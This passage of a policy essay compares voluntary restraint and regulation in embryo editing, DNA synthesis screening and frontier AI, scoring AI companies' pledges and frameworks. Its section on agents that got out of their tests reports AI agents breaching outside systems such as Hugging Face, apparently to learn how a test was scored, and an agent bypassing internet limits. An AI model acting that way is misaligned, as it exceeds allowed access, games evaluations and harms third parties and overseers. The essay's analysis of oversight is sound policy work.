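Several foreign scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plans. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello disapproved and asked not to hear more, but remained an adviser until the news became public. Three Stanford faculty members also knew of He's intentions or had discussed them with him. Stanford investigated and cleared them, saying they had expressed serious concerns to him.

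None of these people made the plan public before a journalist uncovered it that November. Some may have thought that He Jiankui would listen to them, or that they owed him confidentiality. It was also unclear whom they should have told, since no international body collected such reports. The biologists of 1974 worked in a small field and could rely on everyone knowing what the others were doing. Enough people still knew in 2018, but none of them had a duty to act. A World Health Organization advisory committee recommended a reporting system in 2021.

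In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because no Chinese law made embryo editing itself a crime. China changed its criminal code in 2021 so that implanting an edited human embryo can bring up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. In 2024 its science ministry issued ethical guidelines that rule out clinical use.

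Denis Rebrikov, a Russian molecular biologist, also wanted to implant edited embryos, but his government stopped him in time. In 2019 he announced his plan and said he would seek official approval, and the Russian health ministry declared such work premature. Because Rebrikov announced his plan first and asked for permission, he was much easier to stop than He Jiankui.

### Calls for a moratorium

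In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted each government to promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, took part in international discussion and decided that its society broadly agreed. Berg signed, but David Baltimore, who had helped him organise Asilomar, opposed a formal moratorium because he thought it too rigid for a fast-changing field.

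In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that they expected the necessary safety research to take "much more than a decade". At a private conference in Berkeley the following month, a biotechnology entrepreneur said that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

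The three organisations have a reputation to protect, because their members treat patients with edits that can't be passed on to children, and a scandal over edited babies could frighten the public away from those treatments too. But they cannot punish an entrepreneur who ignores them. The moratorium also barely restricts their members, since hardly any of them want to implant edited embryos in the next ten years.

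### The American funding rider

Since December 2015, the US Congress has effectively banned trials of heritable editing that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Such trials need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a paragraph in Congress's annual spending bills stops the agency from considering applications for them. Congress has to renew the paragraph every year.

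Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" and bought time for public debate. But under the rider, a company with promising data cannot ask the FDA what further evidence it would need, as it could under a licensing system, and must instead persuade Congress, wait or go elsewhere.

Laboratory research on embryos remains legal in much of the United States, but since 1996 Congress has refused to fund research that destroys them. The government could influence laboratories in 1976 because it funded them, but it has no such influence over privately funded embryo research. Start-ups present themselves as doing the research that the government won't fund. Palmgren (2025) reports in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* that the entrepreneur Cathy Tie has argued that private companies are needed because academics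 face so many funding restrictions.

Patents are another restraint. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that licenses CRISPR and two newer editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit heritable editing in humans. A company that wants to sell heritable editing would need a licence from the institute wherever the patents apply. Because the institute can sue for infringement, its ban has more force than a professional society's moratorium, but patents expire and do not cover every country.

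### Three start-ups, two closures

In 2025 three American start-ups were considering embryo editing: Bootstrap Bio in California, Manhattan Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco. Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics had closed within about a year. A news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group critical of the field, attributed the closures to money problems and internal conflict.

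Bootstrap Bio, whose website promoted genes for height and intelligence, stopped work in late 2025. Its founder, Chase Denecke, said it had raised some money but could not raise more. Manhattan Genomics closed because its founders, Tie and the biologist Eriona Hysolli, disagreed about where to operate, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Tie said the company returned its investors' money. Accounts differ on whether it closed in March 2026 or some months earlier.

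No regulator closed either company. The American ban may have scared investors away from Bootstrap Bio, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Preventive raised nearly $30 million under the same ban, from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

Preventive says it wants to find out whether newer editing tools can safely correct serious genetic diseases. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington has said that the company does not currently plan to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering any trial. These statements appear in Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian summary of press reports. The promise to publish is useful because outsiders can check whether Preventive keeps it. But the company has not promised never to implant an embryo, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that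 it was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

Tie founded another company, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes the company's New York laboratory, which holds embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. Its scientists take stem cells from the embryos and test whether their tools can correct the faulty genes. Tie hopes the results will eventually persuade Congress to lift the ban.

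### How ready the science is

Editing tools have improved since 2018. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, and the repair sometimes deletes or scrambles nearby code. Newer tools change the code without cutting both strands. According to Undark, researchers testing one such tool in ordinary body cells recently reduced certain unintended changes to fewer than one in 500 edits. Scientists have tested these tools much less in embryos.

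A harder problem is mosaicism, in which an edit changes some of an embryo's cells but not others. Suppose an embryo has 100 cells and 10 of them carry a harmful mistake. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If it takes five at random, there is about a 58 per cent chance that all five look normal, and the test would then reassure the parents about an embryo with a serious fault. Palmgren reports that Junjiu Huang, whose team in China published the first experiment on editing human embryos in 2015, was among the scientists who told *Nature* ten years later that the tools were not ready for clinical use.

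Few couples need embryo editing, because most who carry a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing is the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents when every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States.

If Preventive spent only its $30 million and handled 12 births a year for ten years, it would need $250,000 per birth just to recover the money. That gives a company an incentive to seek much larger markets, such as couples who have only a few healthy embryos, or parents who want taller or cleverer children. Experts doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes as well as upbringing, but a clinic might be able to sell it anyway. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies'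 real business was "baby improvement". Tie denies this and says that Origin is interested only in healthy children.

### Do bans send the work abroad?

The best evidence that they do comes from a related technique, mitochondrial replacement. Doctors move the nucleus of a mother's egg into a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The American rider covers this too. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced that his team had used the technique for a Jordanian couple and transferred the embryo in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. The FDA later warned him to stop marketing the procedure.

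Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 but requires a licence for each case. Doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after the treatment, and are following the children's health. Under the American ban, at least one case went to a country with little supervision. The British system was slower, but it produced work that other doctors can learn from. Britain could not have licensed heritable editing on the same terms in 2018, though, because the evidence on safety was much weaker.

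People have talked about moving embryo editing abroad more than they have done it. Denecke suggested trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, but his company closed. By autumn 2026 none of the American start-ups had announced a pregnancy anywhere. He Jiankui's case does not support the claim either, since he worked in his own country and there is no sign that he took up work American or European scientists had abandoned.

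A company that moves abroad to avoid a ban on pregnancies with edited embryos may face another ban there. A 2020 survey by Baylis and three colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly permitted them. But a determined company needs only one country with weak rules or weak enforcement. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who advises governments and companies, told NPR that she was "very concerned about genome-editing tourism".

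The ban on implanting edited embryos has so far had little effect on careful scientists, because most of them would not implant one even if they could. It therefore cannot do much harm yet by shifting the work elsewhere. That could change if the technique became safe enough to use for a few serious diseases. Careful doctors would then be unable to offer a valuable treatment, desperate parents would have a reason to travel for it, and the case for replacing the ban with licences would be much stronger.

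### DNA made to order

Biologists who need a particular gene can send its sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and mails it to them. In 2002 scientists in New York State showed the danger by making live poliovirus without a sample of the virus. Epstein and colleagues describe how a few companies, including Blue Heron Biotech, began to check their orders voluntarily.

The companies also worried about badly written laws. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to make the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. Two years later Blue Heron and six other companies formed a group to agree on safety practices and lobby for sensible regulation. The group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

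In 2009 gene synthesis companies argued about how much checking was enough. A group founded by German firms had drafted a code under which human experts would examine suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check that would be faster and cheaper but would miss more. Competition might have lowered the standard, but outsiders and other firms criticized the proposal, and its sponsors withdrew it within months. In November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol also required expert review.

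Under the consortium's protocol, a company checks who the customer is and compares the order with a database of dangerous organisms. If the order matches, an expert reviews it and may ask what the customer wants it for. Members have agreed to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to laboratories doing legitimate research. The US health department issued similar guidance in 2010, also voluntary, which some people in the industry thought was weaker than what companies were already doing.

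### The price of checking

As DNA has become cheaper, the time experts spend reviewing orders has become a larger share of the cost. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one order in 20 needs expert review and each review costs $100. That adds $5 to the average order, which is 0.5 per cent of the price of a $1,000 order but 5 per cent of a $100 one. Free screening software can reduce the cost of automated checks, but somebody still has to decide whether an unusual customer is legitimate.

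Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, an American company that makes DNA and screens its orders. He says screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, while a company that skips it may win the customer. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he therefore asks Congress for mandatory rules with real enforcement.

Unlike Responsible Care, the consortium does not appear to have attracted the worst companies, since several founders were screening orders before it existed. Its weakness is that companies unwilling to screen can stay out. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that large suppliers commonly screened their orders by 2024, but smaller ones were inconsistent. In tests of the system, some companies filled orders they should have questioned.

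The Federal Select Agent Program also applies to firms outside the consortium, and it covers some of the DNA from which someone could make a dangerous organism. A company that ships such DNA to an unauthorised customer may be breaking the law, even though no rule requires it to check the order first. The authorities can enforce the law only if they learn of the shipment.

In June 2026, leaders of American companies that make DNA and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI were among the signatories of an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies are concerned about safety, but they would also benefit from the rule because it would put part of the burden of preventing AI-assisted attacks on another industry. The DNA companies may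 also gain an advantage over small competitors. To limit that advantage, Mehta and Hopkins recommend public standards and independent screening services, so that small firms don't have to build their own systems.

### Where screening is compulsory

The American government first tried to use its spending power. A framework issued in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that said they screened orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The White House did not issue the replacement until 5 November 2026, a year and a half later. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological dangers, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

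The new policy no longer relies on suppliers' own assurances. From October 2027, when it takes full effect, federally funded life scientists may buy DNA only from certified suppliers whose screening software the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. The institute will also test the suppliers. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, which may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers is at fault.

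| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy of November 2026 | Federally funded buyers in the life sciences, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 | Suppliers, whoever their customers are, under the Senate bill | Not passed |
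| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue | Under negotiation, with adoption expected in 2027 |

Like the guidelines of 1976, the American policy does not bind people who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. An already careful university biologist who takes federal money will have to buy DNA from a certified supplier, but an unknown buyer with private funding may use any supplier.

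The policy may still restrain that stranger indirectly. A supplier with many university customers may find it simplest to screen every order, although NTI points out that nothing requires it to screen private customers' orders. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to screen. A law covering every supplier would close this gap domestically and remove the price advantage that Gammack complains about.

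It would not bind a foreign company that sells only outside the United States. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers and warns that customers could send their orders to more permissive countries. China has no national screening rule, though BGI and some other large Chinese suppliers belong to the consortium.

The size of the American market gives Congress some influence abroad. American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering all suppliers to the American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. An honest foreign supplier would screen orders to keep its American customers. But someone planning an attack could look for a supplier with no American customers, so rules for access to the American market would need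 support from the governments of countries where such suppliers operate.

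## What AI companies promised voluntarily and what they did

AI developers have a much shorter record of voluntary restraint than DNA suppliers. They made their first major promises to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

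The companies promised to have people attack their models before release to find dangers, and to guard unreleased model weights against theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported faults, to label AI-generated images and audio, and to publish what their models could and could not do. They intended to keep these promises until laws covered the same issues. The White House did not set up any way to check whether the companies kept them.

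### Scoring the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the eight promises. They broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting employees who might steal model weights. For each question, they gave a company a point only if they found supporting evidence in material it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

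The companies scored 53.3 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, although it had signed only five months before evidence collection ended.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, whose LLaMA weights had leaked in 2023. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, and the individual scores they report fit the lower figure. A company that scored zero may still have had good security, since describing its defences publicly could help a thief, and some of the signatories hardly train models at all. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published evidence on two of the three security questions, so the need for secrecy does not fully excuse the others.

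Some of the high marks also mean little. The average for labelling AI-made sound and pictures was 92.2 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. The researchers also marked generously when a promise was vague. For example, every company promised to protect children, and Meta got the point for working with child-safety groups even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

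It is hard to say how much the promises changed what companies did, because a company might have tested its models anyway. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6. Adverse selection could explain the difference if the later companies signed mainly for the reputation. Another possible explanation is that some of the promises did not suit several of the later companies, such as Adobe and Nvidia, which were mainly in other businesses. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 companies after the 2024 election whether they would keep their promises under President Trump. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

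### The Seoul promises and the frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

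After the summit, several companies published or revised safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve of these frameworks with how nuclear power, aviation and finance manage risk. The researchers, who work for the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and decides who is responsible for them.

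The median framework scored 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The frameworks were especially weak on who inside the company could overrule its commercial managers. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored close to zero on plans for finding dangers nobody had listed in advance.

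These scores are much lower than those for the White House promises because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for signs that companies had done what they promised, and applied a lenient standard. Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in the companies' frameworks against standards that older industries took decades to develop. A company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Still, a typical company could triple its score, to 54 per cent, by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

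Many frameworks leave the hardest decisions to the company's discretion, using phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Several also measure a model's risk against that of competitors' models. If every company does this, they can all become less safe without breaking their own rules. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies another reason to keep the wording vague.

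### The ratings of July 2026

By 2026 the leading companies were weakening even their clearest promises. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is not neutral, because it organised the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, but the experts graded independently and the institute averaged their marks.

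In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's average as 2.66, where a B is worth 3. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for preventing a global catastrophe or a loss of human control over AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, none of the nine companies got above a D+ in this category, and six got an F.

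The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. All four companies, or their parents, had signed the promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not reduce. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also signed but had not published a framework two years later. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

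A grade like this mostly reflects policies, disclosures and tests that outsiders can see. The experts considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, and the companies faced a much harsher test in the following months.

### Agents that got out of their tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have since disclosed that their models reached systems outside the tests they were taking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases at Anthropic, in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and further incidents at the other two companies.

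The best known incident began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation the same day. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

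Anthropic itself announced its first three cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Some of these tests dated back to April, so the public learned of them at least three months later. Anthropic either did not notice for most of that time or noticed and waited. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta reported its incident after the other two companies did.

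OpenAI disclosed a later incident more quickly, within five days. On 20 September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Around the time of that disclosure, the company also revealed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

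Both OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI paused all remaining training, testing and other use of its most capable models that involved outside tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its instructions in internal tests.

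### Who counts as careful?

The careful-actor argument assumes that some developers are much more careful than others, and people who use it usually assume they know which ones. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed obvious candidates because they had published frameworks, employed safety researchers, and received two of the three highest grades in the July index. Their agents still broke into other people's systems. Frameworks and good grades don't measure how likely a company's work is to cause harm. If Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly as dangerous as their rivals, it matters much less which company does the work.

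Defenders of these companies can fairly point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta admitted what had happened, and that at least two of them stopped work because of it. Other developers may have had similar incidents and never looked for them. If so, a list of known breaches is better evidence of which developers check for them than of which are careful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Company A runs a million tests, its agents get out in four of them, and it reviews every record. Company B runs 100,000 tests, its agents get out in two, and it reviews a random tenth of its records. Company A reports four breaches, while Company B has about an 80 per cent chance of finding none, even though its agents got out at five times the rate. A journalist who counted reported breaches would probably conclude that Company B was more careful.

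Infosecurity Magazine lists no disclosures from Google or xAI. Their models may have stayed within the limits set for them. But the Future of Life Institute's experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so xAI may have no breaches to report because nobody there is looking for them.

The defence fits some cases better than others. Anthropic announced its own breaches, but Hugging Face discovered the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. OpenAI officials had also known for weeks about the German website that its agents hijacked in the spring. A company that expects its victim to go public gains little by keeping quiet, so its disclosure is weaker evidence of candour. Disclosing a breach that no outsider would have noticed is stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot tell how many such breaches a company has kept to itself.

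Admitting to a breach can also hurt a company. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation of several leading AI companies and expects to demand documents and testimony from executives. If investigators concentrate on companies that have admitted to breaches, other companies will learn not to look for their own. This version of the careful-actor argument favours requiring every large developer to keep records and report incidents, with inspectors to check compliance.

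The pauses show that written promises were a poor guide to behaviour, since companies sometimes did more than they had promised as well as less. Anthropic and OpenAI had weakened their pledges to pause even if competitors did not, but each later stopped some work without waiting for its competitors. They probably had little choice once their agents were attacking strangers, and Anthropic continued most of its work. The August pauses lasted only weeks, so they are a weak test of whether a company that stops alone will lose its place to less careful rivals.

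### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term the President wants federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

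The six companies committed themselves to four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
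3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking covers training as well as release, so it applies to incidents like those of the summer. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, but say they will take them whether or not anyone requires it.

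A company that does not comply with Trump's AI accord faces no penalty. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that no federal agency supervises compliance and no government body certifies it. The companies can choose their own auditors, and Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that they have no common testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised self-policing. The accord does not bind developers that did not sign it.

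Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the accord with the promises companies made under the Biden administration in 2023. Wang and colleagues had concluded from those promises that future ones should be precise, fit each company's business and let the public verify them. The new accord is somewhat more precise, since anyone can tell whether a company has hired an auditor, though not what the auditor must look for. It also has fewer signatories, nearly all of which train leading models, although Nvidia mainly sells chips. It is hardly easier to verify than the 2023 promises, because the auditors report to the company's board, which does not have to publish their findings.

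Outside auditors could still improve on the 2023 commitments, in which the companies promised to let outsiders test their models but did not promise to let anyone check whether the companies' own controls worked. Auditors would learn much more by trying to get an AI agent out of a test environment than by only reading a company's procedures. An auditor who only reads procedures could miss dangers, as may have happened with the certification of Responsible Care.

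The accord might gain some legal force indirectly, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in privacy cases it has treated broken public promises as deception. Baker Botts reports that the FTC's current investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor would be taking a legal risk. A case based on a promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to build, because lawyers could dispute what the word means.

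Antitrust law discourages AI companies from agreeing on common standards. They need to meet to reach an agreement, but Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company that wants to avoid a demanding common standard can now cite its lawyers' advice as a reason not to agree to one.

### The Paris call

The six companies' promises apply to firms based in one country. On 9 November France tried to assemble a wider group with the Paris call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway); ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face; and four civil-society groups, including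 SaferAI.

The signatories' promises are broader than those in the American accord. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models agreed to publish their systems' known risks, make it easier for qualified outsiders to evaluate the systems, and build in ways to shut them down. Non-sensitive test results would go into a public collection in a standard format. This would help people compare different companies' models, which the American accord does not make possible.

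Governments also promised to clarify who is liable when an AI system causes large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Governments and companies agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. If such warnings had worked in July, Hugging Face might have heard from OpenAI about the agents attacking it.

Several important governments took part in the meeting without signing. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, names the leaders of Britain and Japan and the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, among the participants, but lists none of their countries as signatories. The list of participants included no official representative of the European Union, although the EU makes many of the rules for three of the countries that signed. Japan's prime minister stressed that countries might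 monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the declaration. But without regulators to follow it up, he said, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." Libnanews points out that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

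Mistral illustrates his concern. It came last in the July safety index, and the index's experts urged it to publish a full safety framework. It was able to sign the declaration in November without having done so. A declaration that anyone can join without meeting any conditions is open to adverse selection. But OpenAI and Anthropic had much better grades and signed it too, so a bad reputation is not the only reason to join.

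On 21 September, 22 political leaders, including those of Canada, Finland and Norway, called for mandatory testing before release and for a possible United Nations institution to set and verify standards, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. But seven weeks later, those three countries signed a declaration that requires nothing. They may see it as a first step, and a shared format for test results would help a future regulator. A government could also easily cite the declaration as a reason not to pass a law.

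### How to tell whether the companies keep the accord

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the American accord and set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement, which names SpaceX, now xAI's owner, in place of xAI. The last column of the table adds suggestions, not taken from the statement, for what outsiders could look for.

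| Date | What the companies are to do | How firm the wording is | What would be convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "Agreed" | The team can stop a test or a training run without asking the people in charge of the product |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | "Agreed" | The company names the auditor, says what it may examine and lets it publish |
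| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models out of other systems | "Agreed" | The process covers internal tests and training as well as released products |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | "Committed" | The text is public, and outsiders can compare one company's standards with another's |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" | The members are independent of management, and the company reports which problems remain |

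The companies could meet all of these dates without changing much. Crowell & Moring notes that many developers already have internal safety teams, so some could satisfy part of the December deadline by renaming an existing team. An auditor hired at the 31 December deadline would have only a month before the board committees are due to meet, which is hardly enough time to examine a frontier developer's controls. The committees will therefore probably review plans rather than findings.

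A missed deadline would be more informative. The tasks are easy for companies of this size, so a company that had not even named an auditor by early January would show that it did not take the accord seriously. If the White House and the other five companies then said nothing, every signatory would learn that it could ignore the later, harder parts.

Among the developers that signed, xAI is the one to watch most closely. Anthropic already had a senior executive responsible for its safety policy and had committed itself to outside audits, so it could comply with much of the accord without changing its practices. xAI had failed the July index, and the experts found that its thresholds did not affect its decisions about releasing models. By the careful-actor argument, the accord is effective only if it changes what companies like xAI do. If only the companies with the best records comply, they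 will mostly continue their existing practices, and the accord will not affect the more dangerous work.

The next breach will be a better test of the new controls than any of the dates. Disclosure took less than a week in OpenAI's September case and about three months or more in some of Anthropic's. If the controls work, the company responsible should discover an escape before the victim does, tell the victim at once and let the auditor report on the cause. A long period without reported breaches would be harder to interpret, unless the auditors confirmed they had searched the records.

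Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they had done about it and whether they would have done it anyway. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027. No signatory has to publish one, but a company that wanted the public to believe in self-policing would have good reason to.

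## Who bears the cost of rules, and who shapes them

A company can break the White House accord without paying a fine. Breaking a statute costs more, and complying with one often costs more than complying with the accord. Opponents of AI statutes complain that the expense falls on careful companies and on small ones, and they tend to treat these as the same complaint. But small companies can be careless. A rule that drives small companies out of business makes the world more dangerous only if whoever takes over their work is less careful.

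### Careful companies and small ones

Suppose a law requires AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. Testing costs $20 million a year and publishing costs another $1 million. A careful developer that already tests its models pays an extra $1 million, while one that has never tested pays $21 million if it obeys. So a law that requires what careful developers already do can fall hardest on them only if the others disobey. The burden on careful developers grows if the law prescribes different tests from their own and they have to test twice.

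Fixed costs burden small companies more because they do not depend on a company's size. Suppose a safety plan, a few specialists and an annual audit cost any developer $3 million. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $30 million, but only 0.01 per cent for one with sales of $30 billion. If each company's profit before paying for these is 8 per cent of revenue, the rule costs the small company more than its entire profit of $2.4 million, and the large company 0.125 per cent of its profit.

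Lawmakers can exempt small companies or require less of them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House, would scale its audits to a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Exemptions are risky where small companies can do as much harm as large ones. A DNA supplier with ten employees can ship the same dangerous sequence as a supplier with a thousand. The risk is lower for frontier AI, because few small companies can afford to train a leading model.

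### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

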